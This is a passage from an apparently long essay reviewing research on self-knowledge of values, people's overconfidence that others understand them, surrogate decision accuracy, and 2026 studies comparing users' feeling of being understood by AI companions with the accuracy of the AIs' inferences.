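| Long shot | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

When players chose between the two bets, each was about equally popular. Later, the researchers asked players for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent put a higher price on the long shot. If they had a settled preference, they should have asked more for the safer bet.

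This is called a preference reversal, and it can cost money. Suppose a player prefers the safer bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for 12, let her trade it for the safer bet, and buy that back for 8. She would then have no bet and 4 fewer chips, and the experimenter could start again.

Reversals seem to happen because people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win, 79 chips, and don't lower it enough for the poor odds. When they choose between bets, they don't have to name an amount of money, so they give the odds more weight. When Slovic and others replaced the cash prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to the cinema, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent.

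Economists tried hard to eliminate the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott listed 13 possible objections and allowed for them, but still found reversals. Other researchers eliminated the effect in markets where participants made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if they were inconsistent. People can evidently learn to have consistent preferences about bets. But Ruth will probably decide only once whether to give up her job for a workshop, so she has no chance to practise.

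People may well have firmer views about their families than about the price of an unfamiliar gamble. Still, the assistant could ask Ruth about the same two values in several ways. It could ask her to rate the importance of each, choose between two jobs, or say how much pay she would give up to be her own boss. The question about pay draws attention to money, as asking for a selling price did with the gambles. If the three methods put her values in different orders, it is not obvious which order the assistant should treat as hers, and she could sincerely confirm whichever one matched her answer to the last question.

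Slovic opens his article with a joke by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. If Ruth's priorities are like the third umpire's pitches, no description of them can be right or wrong until she has been asked, and her answer partly determines which it is. That seems too strong for values in general, since Ruth loved her daughter before anyone asked about her values. It is more plausible for the exact order in which she ranks two things she cares about a great deal.

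### A rule that meets a new case

People also have values they cannot put into words in advance. Tomas's rule in his print shop is to print what the customer pays for without judging it. He has printed leaflets for parties he would never vote for and posters for a church whose teaching he dislikes. If an assistant told him that he values treating every customer alike, he would agree and could give a dozen examples.

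A man orders 500 leaflets accusing a neighbour, by name, of stealing from a charity. Tomas asks what evidence he has, and when the man has none, Tomas refuses the job. He doesn't feel he is making an exception to save himself trouble, since the customer is a regular and the neighbour would never know who printed the leaflets. He now thinks the rule was wrong as he used to state it.

Tomas stated the rule honestly, but he had never needed an exception to it before. Some of his values were tacit, meaning that they could guide his decisions although he had never expressed them, much as people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the grammar. The rule also depended on his assumption that a leaflet could do nothing worse than annoy someone. Two of his values, fairness to customers and not harming the innocent, had never conflicted in the shop before.

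It is hard to say whether Tomas discovered a value he already had or formed it that morning, a question that philosophers of self-knowledge have also debated. Either way, he could not have corrected the assistant the day before. A longer interview might not have helped, because someone would have had to think of the leaflets. He still cannot list the other cases in which he would refuse; for example, he might or might not print an unkind joke about the mayor.

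### Evidence that people know what they weigh

The experiments so far suggest that people know their own values poorly, but most were designed to catch people making mistakes. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) aimed to measure how much people get right.

In one study, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, which differed in nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much they had cared about each feature. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate how much each feature had influenced them, and compared these estimates with the reports. The average correlation was 0.80. It was 0.86 in a second study that gave each participant a different set of choices, and 0.57 in a third about films, in which participants had to watch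 the trailer of one film they had picked. 147 decision scientists who were given a description of the experiments on homes predicted an average correlation of only 0.44.

About half the participants in the studies of homes had relied on one feature, which is easy to report. Excluding these participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People may also have just known what renters generally care about, which would be Cronbach's stereotype accuracy again. To test this, the researchers showed other people all 100 of a participant's choices and paid them to guess the weights accurately. These observers' correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So participants knew something about themselves that a motivated outsider could not work out from the same choices.

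Morris and colleagues also explain why some earlier studies found so little self-knowledge. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone adds up all the features of each option. Only 40 percent of participants in the new studies did so, and the rest used shortcuts such as comparing homes on a single feature. Someone who accurately reports using a shortcut will seem mistaken to a researcher whose model doesn't include it.

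These results are the best reason to take a user's word seriously, but the conditions favoured accurate self-reports. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the program listed every feature in a table. Ruth had no such table when her friend offered her the partnership. The experiments also had no unlisted influence like the position of the stockings or the presence of other witnesses. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may be less aware of influences that are not spelled out, and may prefer not to know their own biases in choices about other people.

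Accuracy also varied from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and the researchers could not find out why. People's answers to questionnaires about how well they understood themselves did not predict it. If Ruth feels that she knows herself well, that is only weak evidence that she does.

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* reports weaker self-knowledge among parents choosing between schools. The importance parents said they gave each feature of a school had a correlation of only about 0.4 with its actual weight in their choices. Following their stated weights would have changed about 16 percent of those choices.

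The gap between 0.4 and 0.8 is partly due to method. In the study of parents, researchers took one feature at a time and tested whether parents who said they cared more about it than others also gave it more weight, so knowing what most parents want was no help. The 0.80 comes from comparing the features within each person, where such knowledge does help. When Morris and colleagues allowed for some features mattering more to people in general, they got figures between 0.52 and 0.74, still higher than the parents' results. Schools may be harder to judge than rented homes, or parents may be more reluctant to admit what they look for.

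The stability of people's answers over time also supports self-report, since people who invented their opinions afresh each time would not be so consistent. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiment, ratings of the statements the researchers had left alone shifted by only about 2 points out of 100 on average over a week, although about one in eight crossed the midpoint. The researchers also cite a study by Sears and Funk in which party allegiance stayed the same over almost four decades.

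But stability shows only that people have something lasting to report, not that their reports match what guides their choices. Ruth could say every year for ten years that she puts independence first and be wrong each time. An answer she constructs on the spot can also be stable, if the same question leads her through the same steps.

### Which claims a user can check

Ruth is well placed to check claims about what she wants and cares about, such as that she would like to run a workshop or that freedom at work matters to her. She can reject such a claim most reliably when it contradicts something she feels strongly and has thought about. But many of these claims, like Barnum statements, are general enough to fit almost anyone.

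A person can probably judge fairly well what matters to her in choices she makes often, when the considerations are easy to see. If she has looked through hundreds of job advertisements, she should know roughly how much pay, hours and commute each matter to her. A claim about how much each one matters is specific enough to be wrong, and Morris and colleagues' results suggest that she would often notice if it were.

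Ruth can only partly check a claim about why she made a particular decision. She can say what she was thinking about when she turned down the partnership, and this may rule out some explanations. If the assistant says she refused because of a clause in a contract she never read, it is wrong. But she cannot confirm that the real cause was fear for her savings rather than her friend's manner that day or a bad week at work. If she agrees, she is only saying that the explanation is plausible, which the assistant presumably already thought.

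Ruth is least able to check a rule that is supposed to hold without exception, or a ranking of two values she has rarely had to choose between. "You put independence before security" is such a ranking. Ruth can say which of the two she thinks about more and which she would like to put first. But to say whether she would sign the lease, she has to predict her own behavior, and she has little experience to base that prediction on.

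## How well people judge whether another person understood them

Ruth has had far more practice judging whether people understand her than whether software does. How accurately people judge whether others understand them gives a baseline for her judgment of the assistant. For decades, listening researchers mostly recorded whether speakers felt heard, so the useful experiments here are those that also checked what the listener had understood.

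### Getting a meaning across

Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, gave 40 pairs of people 16 ambiguous sentences, such as "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. One person read each sentence aloud, trying to convey a meaning the researchers had assigned, and the other guessed the meaning. After each sentence, the speaker turned away to avoid seeing the listener's face and estimated whether the listener had understood the intended meaning.

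Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72 percent of the time. Listeners had understood 61 percent of the sentences, when guessing would have given about half. Listeners were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

An overestimate of 11 points is modest, but it doesn't show how often speakers felt understood when they weren't. The student newspaper Chicago Maroon and Schonwlad, in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, both report that 46 percent of the speakers' "understood" verdicts were wrong. That can't be squared with the other figures. The numbers do fit if speakers felt understood for 46 percent of the sentences that listeners got wrong, and for 88 percent of those that listeners got right:

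0.61 × 0.88 + 0.39 × 0.46 = 0.72

On this reading, a speaker's impression of being understood has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 (0.88 / 0.46). It raises the probability that the listener understood from 61 to 75 percent.

Another 37 people listened to recordings of the speakers, knowing what each sentence was supposed to mean. They thought the original listeners had understood 56 percent of the time, slightly below the actual rate, so knowing the intended meaning was not enough to cause the speakers' overestimate. Keysar suggests that the effort of speaking makes people worse at judging whether they were understood, and that speakers think their pauses and stresses make their meaning clear when others hardly hear them.

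Twenty years later, Lau, Geipel and colleagues made the task harder in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*. They sat 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers back to back, and one person in each pair said a phrase with one of four assigned meanings. "What have you been up to?", for example, could express suspicion of an affair, suspicion of a surprise party, anger about a late arrival or simple curiosity. Listeners picked the right meaning 44 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Speakers thought the figure was 70 percent, and listeners thought it was 85 percent.

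The researchers then played the recordings to 120 Americans who knew no Chinese. The Americans were right 35 percent of the time, so tone of voice evidently carries some meaning across languages. But they believed they were right 65 percent of the time, and the speakers, who knew that these listeners didn't understand Chinese, expected them to be right 50 percent of the time.

Among pairs who shared a language, speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong half the time. Even when the listener also thought the message had got through, it had done so in only 52 percent of cases. Similarly, if Ruth feels that an assistant understands her, the assistant's expressed confidence may add little evidence that it does.

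Listeners can overestimate their understanding more when a language is closer to their own. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italians overestimated their understanding more when they heard Spanish than when they heard a distant Chinese dialect, while Mandarin speakers overestimated theirs more when they heard the Chinese dialect.

These speakers could not converse with their listeners. In ordinary conversation, people ask what the other person meant and correct mistakes, so the error rates would probably be lower. But the researchers had also warned everyone that the phrases were ambiguous, and people don't get that warning in ordinary conversation. Lau and colleagues also point to a study of hospital shift changes, where the departing doctor could talk freely with the arriving one. For 60 percent of patients, the arriving doctor did not identify what the departing doctor considered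 most important, yet both thought the handover had gone well.

Feedback can be ambiguous. Lau and colleagues describe a man named Y. Bassok, whose travel agent asked for his first initial. He said "Y", but she heard this as "why" and replied that they needed it for the reservation. He caught the mistake, told her that Y was the initial and spelled his surname, ending with O and K. The agent apparently heard those two letters as "OK", because the ticket she sent was made out to Y. Bass.

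### The illusion of transparency

Speakers overestimate their success partly because they know what they are thinking and can't fully set it aside. Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec (1998), in *The illusion of transparency*, gave this name to people's tendency to overestimate how well others can discern their internal states. In their account, people start from their own vivid experience and adjust too little for the other person's ignorance of it. They tested this partly by having people lie to an audience. According to You Are Not So Smart's *The Illusion of Transparency* (2010), the liars expected to be caught about half the time but were caught about a quarter of the time.

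Lies are a special case, since a nervous liar has reason to fear exposure. Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) studied negotiators, whose situation is closer to the question about values. Those who were trying to hide their preferences thought they had given away more than they had. Experienced negotiators who were trying to reveal some of their preferences also overestimated how well their partners had discerned them. So people may believe they have made their priorities plain when they haven't, even if they want the other person to know.

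The illusion doesn't fully explain the results of the experiments with ambiguous phrases. Listeners had no private knowledge of the intended meaning, yet they overestimated their understanding even more than the speakers did. Lau and colleagues think general overconfidence also contributes, because people seldom learn which of their guesses were wrong.

### Whether the listener was listening

Attention is simpler to test than understanding, and a listener whose mind has wandered has probably missed something. *Conveying and Detecting Listening During Live Conversation* (Collins, Minson and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 1,225 people, in which listeners' minds wandered 24 percent of the time and speakers often failed to notice.

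UCLA Anderson Review's *The Listening Gap* describes a study in which 200 people talked in pairs over Zoom for 25 minutes. Every five minutes, they privately reported whether they were listening or whether they thought their partner was. Speakers were right 70 percent of the time. If minds also wandered 24 percent of the time in these conversations, a speaker who always assumed that the partner was listening would have been right 76 percent of the time.

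Nearly 80 percent of speakers still felt heard when the listener's mind had wandered. Together with the other two figures, this implies that about 86 percent felt heard when the listener was paying attention, which is only slightly more.

The researchers also controlled how well people listened. They had pairs talk in a room where a screen played commercials. They told some listeners to watch the screen, some to watch it while pretending to listen, and some to pay attention to their partner. Speakers' average ratings of how well their partners had listened ranged only from 5.18 to 5.42 on a six-point scale. In a Zoom experiment with over 300 people, the researchers garbled part of what some listeners heard and asked all the listeners to act like excellent listeners. Speakers rated listeners' engagement at 6.22 out of 7 when the listeners had heard everything and at 6.00 when they had heard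 a quarter of it.

Being absorbed in talking doesn't fully explain these speakers' mistakes. Outsiders who watched clips of the conversations identified which instruction a listener had received 37 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing. People who watched silent clips of themselves were wrong 36 percent of the time about whether they had been listening properly. Attentive and inattentive listeners apparently look much the same, so a more perceptive speaker would probably do little better.

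But attention is only the first step in understanding. *From Conversation to Connection* (Collins, 2024) divides listening into attending to what someone says, processing it, and showing that one has done both. The speaker can observe only the last of these. A listener can also stop paying attention without much harm. In *Mind wandering during conversations affects subjective but not objective outcomes*, Faber, Rees and D'Mello had 144 people negotiate by computer. Their minds wandered about 19 percent of the time, which affected how they felt about the conversation but not what they achieved in it.

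The published percentages make it possible to estimate how much a speaker's impression was worth in each experiment:

| | Felt understood or heard when they were | Felt understood or heard when they weren't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keysar and Henly | 88% | 46% | 1.9 |
| Lau and colleagues, shared language | 80% | 63% | 1.3 |
| Lau and colleagues, no shared language | 54% | 48% | 1.1 |
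| Collins and colleagues | 86% | 80% | 1.1 |

Keysar and Henly's speakers may have done better because some of their sentences were ambiguous in ways that intonation obviously couldn't resolve. In "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses", for example, intonation can't show whether "letter" means a piece of mail or a letter of the alphabet. Speakers seem to have realised this, since they overestimated their success less often with such sentences. Even so, a ratio of 1.9 would raise a probability of 0.5 only to 0.66.

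### Couples and friends

Lau and colleagues cite evidence that speakers overestimate how well they are understood even more with close friends than with strangers. This may be because people assume a friend already knows what they mean, and so take less care to explain it.

The psychologists William Swann and Michael Gill (1997) studied instead how well people knew their dating partners and roommates. People who had been together longer were more confident about what their partners were like, but not more accurate. Swann and Gill argued that time together gives people a richer and more coherent picture of someone, which makes them confident whether or not the picture is true. An assistant's memory of Ruth also grows richer every month, and she may judge its accuracy by how detailed it is.

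William Ickes developed a test of actual understanding in couples. It measures empathic accuracy, which is how well someone infers another person's thoughts and feelings from moment to moment. Researchers film two people talking. Each person then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Their partner watches the same recording and guesses what they were thinking or feeling at each of those points. Independent raters score the guesses.

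Empathic accuracy is only weakly related to how happy a couple is. Haran Sened and colleagues (2017) combined the results of 21 studies and found that its correlation with relationship satisfaction was about 0.13. Accuracy can even be unwelcome. Simpson, Ickes and Blackston (1995) had dating couples discuss attractive strangers whom one of them might meet, and the couples who read each other least accurately in this threatening situation were more likely to be together four months later.

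Monique Pollmann and Catrin Finkenauer (2009) followed 199 newlywed couples and found that spouses who felt they understood each other, and felt understood, were happier in the marriage. How much they actually knew about each other made little difference to their happiness. The feeling could be partly a result of the happiness, since happy couples may give each other the benefit of the doubt.

When someone tells their spouse "you understand me", they may also mean "you care about me". *Listening and the pursuit of communal relationships* (Lemay, Le and Clark, 2023) reviews evidence that good listening signals concern for the speaker and makes people feel valued. If feeling understood is partly a judgement about goodwill, it is an unreliable measure of what the spouse knows, even though it is a sensible thing to want in a marriage. Similarly, a user who keeps talking to an AI assistant because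 she feels understood may be responding to its warmth.

### Relatives who decide for a patient

When a patient is too ill to make decisions, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. The relative, known as a surrogate, has to predict how the patient would weigh a longer life against pain, disability or dependence on others. Surrogates are the closest human counterpart to an AI assistant that infers a user's values and acts on them.

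When a patient can no longer answer, nobody can check whether a surrogate has correctly predicted which treatments the patient would want. Researchers therefore use imagined cases, as *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains. A patient who is well enough to answer reads, for example, that a stroke has left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine, and says which treatments they would want. The surrogate separately predicts the patient's answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies of this kind, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68 percent of the time.

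Some of that 68 percent comes from knowing what most people want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 surrogates predicted whether a patient would accept a clot-dissolving drug, and 96 percent were right. In all, 97.5 percent of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5 percent of surrogates predicted that their patient would want it. Random pairing would therefore have produced 95 percent agreement. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18, and it was −0.02 in a scenario about joining a clinical trial. This is an example of Cronbach's stereotype accuracy, because surrogates were nearly always right about the drug without showing much knowledge of the particular patient.

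Patients nevertheless trust their surrogates to know what they would want. *Substituted judgment* compared elderly patients' decisions about resuscitation with what their close relatives and doctors predicted they would choose. About nine in ten patients expected both their relatives and their doctors to represent their wishes accurately, but neither group predicted those wishes reliably when the scenario included dementia.

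Surrogates were also confident in a study by Terri Fried of Yale, reported by Medical Xpress (2018). In the study, 349 older patients said whether they would find each of three outcomes acceptable, including being bedbound and having a severe cognitive disability. Seventy-five percent of their surrogates were extremely confident that they knew the patient's wishes, but only 21 percent were right about all three outcomes. That is far below 68 percent at least partly because it is harder to be right about three outcomes than about one. A surrogate with a 60 percent chance of being right about each would be right about all three only 22 percent of the time, if the errors were independent.

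*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* describes a study of dialysis patients in which only 35 percent of surrogates agreed with the patient about the goals of care, and confident surrogates were not much more likely to agree than others.

Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other surrogates were no more accurate when they had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand, or when the patient had chosen them. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, suggests that discussion only makes surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. Surrogates interviewed for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* said that earlier conversations had made them confident they were deciding rightly. Talking may still help in ways these studies missed, since a vague chat about not wanting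 "to be a burden" and a detailed discussion of ventilators can both count as prior discussion. But months of conversation between Ruth and her assistant don't by themselves make it likely that the assistant knows what she would choose.

The same study suggests that some of the errors arose because surrogates wanted to respect their partners' wishes but could not put their own entirely aside. Partners often differed in how much risk they would accept. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether other methods might predict people's wishes better, and researchers have since proposed software to do this.

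### From human listeners to language models

Much of what misleads speakers about human listeners also misleads them about an AI. For example, a user named Ruth might type "I'm tired of asking permission" while remembering the manager who refused her a day off for her daughter's concert. The assistant has only that sentence, unless she has told it the rest. If it answers that freedom clearly matters to her, she may think it understood everything she was remembering. If it misunderstood her, she is also unlikely to find out later.

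A human listener can draw on information that a language model lacks. A friend who has raised a child on one salary knows from experience why Ruth might hesitate over the lease, though the friend may also assume that Ruth feels as she did. A model's knowledge of such things comes from what other people have written. In person, Ruth could also notice if her friend looked puzzled. Text removes that cue, but it also removes the nods that misled speakers in Collins and colleagues' experiments, so it is hard to say whether Ruth is worse off without both.

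Fluency is a bigger difference between people and language models. Nodding is easy to fake, so UCLA Anderson Review recommends Collins's alternative, which is to show attention in words by paraphrasing, referring back to something the speaker said earlier or asking a follow-up question. These are good signs in a person because they are hard to produce without having listened, but a language model produces them easily. A correct paraphrase does show that the model has processed Ruth's words, which is more than a nod shows. But the model can state a mistaken conclusion about her values as smoothly as a correct one, without the hesitation that might reveal that a friend was guessing.

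Ruth can read the assistant's conclusion, whereas Keysar and Henly's speakers had to guess what the listener had understood. If the listener had said "so the man had the gun", a speaker who meant that Angela had it would have recognized the misunderstanding at once. Similarly, if the assistant writes that Ruth wants to leave because of her pay, and she meant her manager, she can be certain that it's wrong and correct it. She can't be as certain when the assistant writes that she puts independence before security, because she knows what she meant by her sentences but has never had to decide which of the two matters more to her.

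## Feeling understood by an AI compared with its accuracy

Few researchers have measured both how well people felt an AI understood them and how accurate the AI was. Two studies from 2026 come closest, one about values and the other about emotions. Many other experiments measured only the feeling, so they are mainly useful for learning what produces it.

### A month of chatting with Day

Yun and colleagues designed the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit to study how people react when an AI describes their values, not to test the AI, but they collected enough data to compare those reactions with the AI's accuracy. Their 20 participants were in their twenties. On average, each sent 159 messages to the chatbot, Day, and spent 3.3 hours with it, although the study required only 40 minutes.

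Day ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions to behave like a human friend who eats, sleeps and gets bored. Before each session, another model read the earlier chats and gave Day a profile of the participant, shared memories to bring up and a list of goals. In one version, that model also looked for the person's "core motivations, fears, values", so the conversations were less casual than they probably seemed.

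Afterwards, each participant had a long three-stage interview. They first explored a graph of the topics they had discussed, about 110 per person. They could click on any topic to see the messages it was based on and the AI's reasoning. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that the graph was accurate.

Next, they read four answers to each of five questions and rated from 1 to 6 how much each answer was like them. Two questions were the same for everyone: one about wealth, and one about whether community or individual freedom matters more. Participants had written the other three themselves, as questions they would ask a possible friend, such as "What does love mean to you?" An AI had written all four answers, each time posing as a different version of the participant, and participants did not know which was which. These were the average ratings:

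| What the AI's answer was based on | Wealth | Community or freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The participant's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random questionnaire scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The opposite of what the chats suggested | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

In the last stage, participants compared charts of the 19 values in Schwartz's questionnaire, again without labels. One chart showed their own answers and another showed the AI's predictions from their chats. Fifteen preferred the chart of their own answers and five preferred the AI's. If everyone had guessed, 15 or more would have picked their own chart only about 2 percent of the time. The researchers then revealed which chart was which and let participants read the AI's reasons for each of its 57 predictions.

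### Telling one's own persona from the others

The blind ratings are good evidence that people can tell when an AI has their outlook roughly right. If the ratings follow bell curves and a 4 or more counts as approval, participants would have approved roughly 85 to 93 percent of the answers based on their chats, 46 to 56 percent of those based on random scores, and 18 to 40 percent of the opposite ones.

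Compared with random scores, that gives likelihood ratios of about 1.5 to 2.0, so approval would raise the probability that an answer came from the participant's own chats from 0.5 to 0.61–0.67. Compared with the opposite answers, the ratios are 2.3 to 4.7, and the probability rises to 0.70–0.82. So participants noticed the difference, but would still have approved about half of the answers that contained nothing about them. Two of them said the random answers were pleasant or general enough to suit almost any values, like a Barnum description.

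The AI had no access to the participant's chats when it wrote the answers based on questionnaire scores or random scores, so it could not copy the participant's style or mention their hobbies. Answers based on real scores were still rated 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than those based on random scores, which suggests that people recognise values they have reported themselves, even without personal details. Answers based on a month of chats were rated only up to 0.45 points higher than those based on the 19 questionnaire scores, and slightly lower on wealth.

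However, random scores produce an unusual person, who may value power above kindness, for example. Participants could therefore reject many of these answers just by knowing that their own values were fairly normal. In one published example, the random persona called wealth a way to have a good time and had no interest in "grand societal duties". An answer based on the average participant's scores would have been harder to reject, and one based on another participant's chats would have been even harder. Yun and colleagues tested neither, so their experiment does not qualify as a recognition test.

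The ratings also don't separate an answer's opinion from its style. The researchers allowed this because people in a pilot study naturally judged both at once, and style then attracted more comments than anything else. In one published set of answers, the chat-based persona began with "Hmm, that's a tough one", while the opposite persona wrote stiffly and used the phrase "I would posit". A participant could have rejected the second answer on tone alone. Personal facts could also reveal which answer was based on a participant's chats. One woman said hers felt personal because it mentioned national parks and her fear of heights.

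Participants could even give full marks to a wrong answer. One participant's question for a possible friend was about their Myers-Briggs personality type. The chat-based persona replied that it was probably an INFJ, an introverted type, and she rated the answer 6 out of 6. She is an extravert, but thought the guess was fair because Day knew her only from a chatroom. Her rating evidently measured whether the answer was reasonable and sounded like her, not whether it was true.

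### How accurate the AI's value profiles were

The AI's scores for the 19 values had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with participants' own. Yun and colleagues applied Schwartz's correction, which subtracts each person's average score, but they do not report subtracting the average profile across participants. The 0.58 therefore doesn't measure how well the AI identified what distinguishes one participant from another. Some of it reflects priorities most people share, such as caring more about their friends than about owning expensive things.

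It is hard to say how much. Zhong and colleagues' models reached correlations of up to 0.60 without any information about the person. Those models answered a different questionnaire, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a correlation of 0.58 would not have stood out among their results.

Measuring agreement one value at a time gives a better idea of what the AI had learned. For each value, Yun and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa, which penalises large misses more than small ones. This measure compares different people's answers on the same value, so the AI gets little credit for predicting the answers most people give. The kappas ranged from 0.01 to 0.48 and averaged about 0.25, so the AI's predictions captured only a little of how participants differed.

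The value of forming one's own opinions shows why this matters. The AI's answers came within one point of the participant's 75 percent of the time, yet kappa was 0.01. Nearly everyone likes to think for themselves, so the AI could come close by predicting high scores for everyone. (No AI could have done much better here, because participants' own answers to the three questions on this value were barely consistent with one another.)

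The two values in the assistant's claim about Ruth, freedom of action and personal security, had kappas of 0.32 and 0.31, only slightly above the average. The AI also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. An assistant with the same bias would tend to tell Ruth that she puts independence first whether or not she does, and would probably misjudge Tomas in the same direction.

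All these figures measure the AI against participants' questionnaire answers, which some participants doubted. One of the five who preferred the AI's chart realised she had misread several questions. Another thought that, as a Korean, she tended to choose answers in the middle. If they were right, some of the AI's apparent errors were errors in the questionnaire answers, and its true accuracy was somewhat higher.

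### When an explanation changes the verdict

A user's verdict can shift without new evidence about the user. In the clearest example, a man rated his country's security 5 out of 6, read the AI's argument for a 2 and decided that the AI was right. He had sent Day only 70 messages, the fewest of any participant, and the AI treated his silence on the subject as indifference.

Shortly before reading that argument, he had compared the two unlabelled charts and preferred the one made from his own answers. Yun and colleagues attribute his change of mind to automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. He might also have been right to reconsider. He thought the AI may have picked up what he really believed, while his questionnaire showed what he wanted to believe. But he was not a very selective judge, since on one question he had given 6 out of 6 to both the chat-based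 answer and its opposite, explaining that they didn't contradict each other.

Other participants also revised their opinions. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that several people noticed this bias in themselves as it was happening. Noticing it did not necessarily protect them from it. In a related study of the chatbot Day, 22 people learned that it had been following programmed strategies. All of them saw it differently afterwards, but they still talked about what Day "wanted".

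Explanations also helped participants catch mistakes. The AI gave one man a 2 for wanting to be wealthy, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab. He had given himself a 5, and he called the connection "super forced". Another man rejected the AI's claim that he liked power over people, which it had based on his playful attempts to provoke the chatbot. He agreed that the explanation sounded like him but not that it described what he cared about.

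People seem to catch errors most easily when the evidence is concrete. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 18 ChatGPT users rated 77 percent of the inferences about them as accurate. The inferences they rejected included one that treated the contents of a job advertisement as facts about the applicant, one that gave a user the wrong name, and one that treated a single request as a habit. Noticing such mistakes takes little self-knowledge. The researchers did not mix in inferences about other people, so the study does not show how often users would have approved inferences that weren't about them. Users also tended to find the inferences they rated accurate more useful, with a correlation of 0.65, so they may have been partly judging whether they liked what they read.

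By the end of Yun's study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values, while only seven agreed that AI systems can have them. Some of the 13 may have thought so before the study began. They also answered after a long interview in which they had read the AI's reasons, so they may have been responding to its persuasiveness as much as its accuracy. The study's data could show whether the people with the most accurate profiles were also the most convinced, although with 20 people only a correlation of about 0.44 or more would be statistically significant.

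### Felt understanding and errors about emotions

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people felt better understood when an AI was more accurate, but it studied emotions rather than values. The AI companion in the study, also called PAIR, helps people deal with everyday emotional events. Nineteen US adults used it for two weeks and completed 1,093 sessions, half of which lasted less than three minutes.

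A user began each session by describing an event. Claude Opus 4.8 used the description to estimate, on nine-point scales, how pleasant the user's feelings were, how calm or agitated they were, and how much in control the user felt. The user rated the same three things without seeing the estimates. PAIR then asked about the event, acknowledged the emotion and suggested something to do about it. At the end, the user rated their emotions again and rated from 1 to 7 how well PAIR had understood them.

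PAIR's estimates of pleasantness were off by 1.2 points on average and had a correlation of 0.68 with users' own ratings. The correlation was 0.54 for the sense of control and only 0.24 for agitation. PAIR worked from text even when people spoke, so it could not use their tone of voice. One user complained that it took her emotions as "way too extreme".

Felt understanding averaged 5.45 out of 7 and had little to do with any of this. If people felt better understood when the estimates were closer, their ratings would fall as the errors grew, and the correlations would be negative. The 95 percent intervals for the rank correlations were:

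| Emotion scale | Correlation between felt understanding and error |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.17 to 0.15 |
| Agitation | −0.08 to 0.13 |
| Control | −0.05 to 0.26 |

All three intervals include zero. The data are compatible with a weak link for pleasantness but rule out a strong one on any scale. If there is any relationship for control, it is probably negative.

Several things other than poor judgment by users could explain this result. Users judged the conversation without seeing PAIR's numerical estimates, and by the end PAIR had usually asked questions and learned more than it knew when it made its first estimate. Someone upset about a friend may care much more about whether PAIR understood why she was upset than whether it rated her agitation 5 or 6. Errors of about a point could also reflect how people use a nine-point scale, and such random noise would hide a real relationship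 between accuracy and feeling understood. The analysis also pooled sessions from different people, some of whom may give higher ratings than others.

Even so, the result is a reason for caution about values, because it should be easier to judge whether an AI has understood an emotion. People in the middle of an emotion have a fairly good idea of how they feel, and Quan and colleagues' participants had written their answer down minutes earlier. Ruth has no such answer to compare with the assistant's claim about independence and security. Her sense of being understood is unlikely to track the accuracy of that claim much better than the PAIR users' sense tracked errors about their moods. The study still used self-report to judge accuracy, but users gave their first ratings before the conversation, so PAIR could not have influenced those ratings.

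Felt understanding rose slightly with improvement in mood, with a correlation of 0.13 (interval 0.06 to 0.21), so the two shared less than 2 percent of their variation. Being understood may have cheered people up, or they may have credited PAIR with understanding because they felt better. Several participants said that describing a problem was itself a relief or helped them organise their thoughts, but the study had no comparison group that wrote about their day without an AI.

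Participants also rated how much PAIR had learned about them over time at 5.37 out of 7 on average, but its errors about pleasantness did not fall reliably over the two weeks. Their ratings of how well it understood them in each session did not rise reliably either. Nine participants described changing how they wrote to PAIR, and one learned to state her emotions outright. Another could not tell whether the system had improved or she had become better at using it. The same could happen to Ruth over several months if she learned to phrase things in ways that got the replies she wanted.

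### Questions, acknowledgement and memory

Accuracy explains little of the feeling of being understood, so something else must produce it. Quan and colleagues interviewed all 19 of their participants, and 14 valued PAIR's clarifying and follow-up questions. They felt understood when it asked about their situation and acknowledged their emotion before giving advice. One said that PAIR had a good grasp of things after three or four exchanges.

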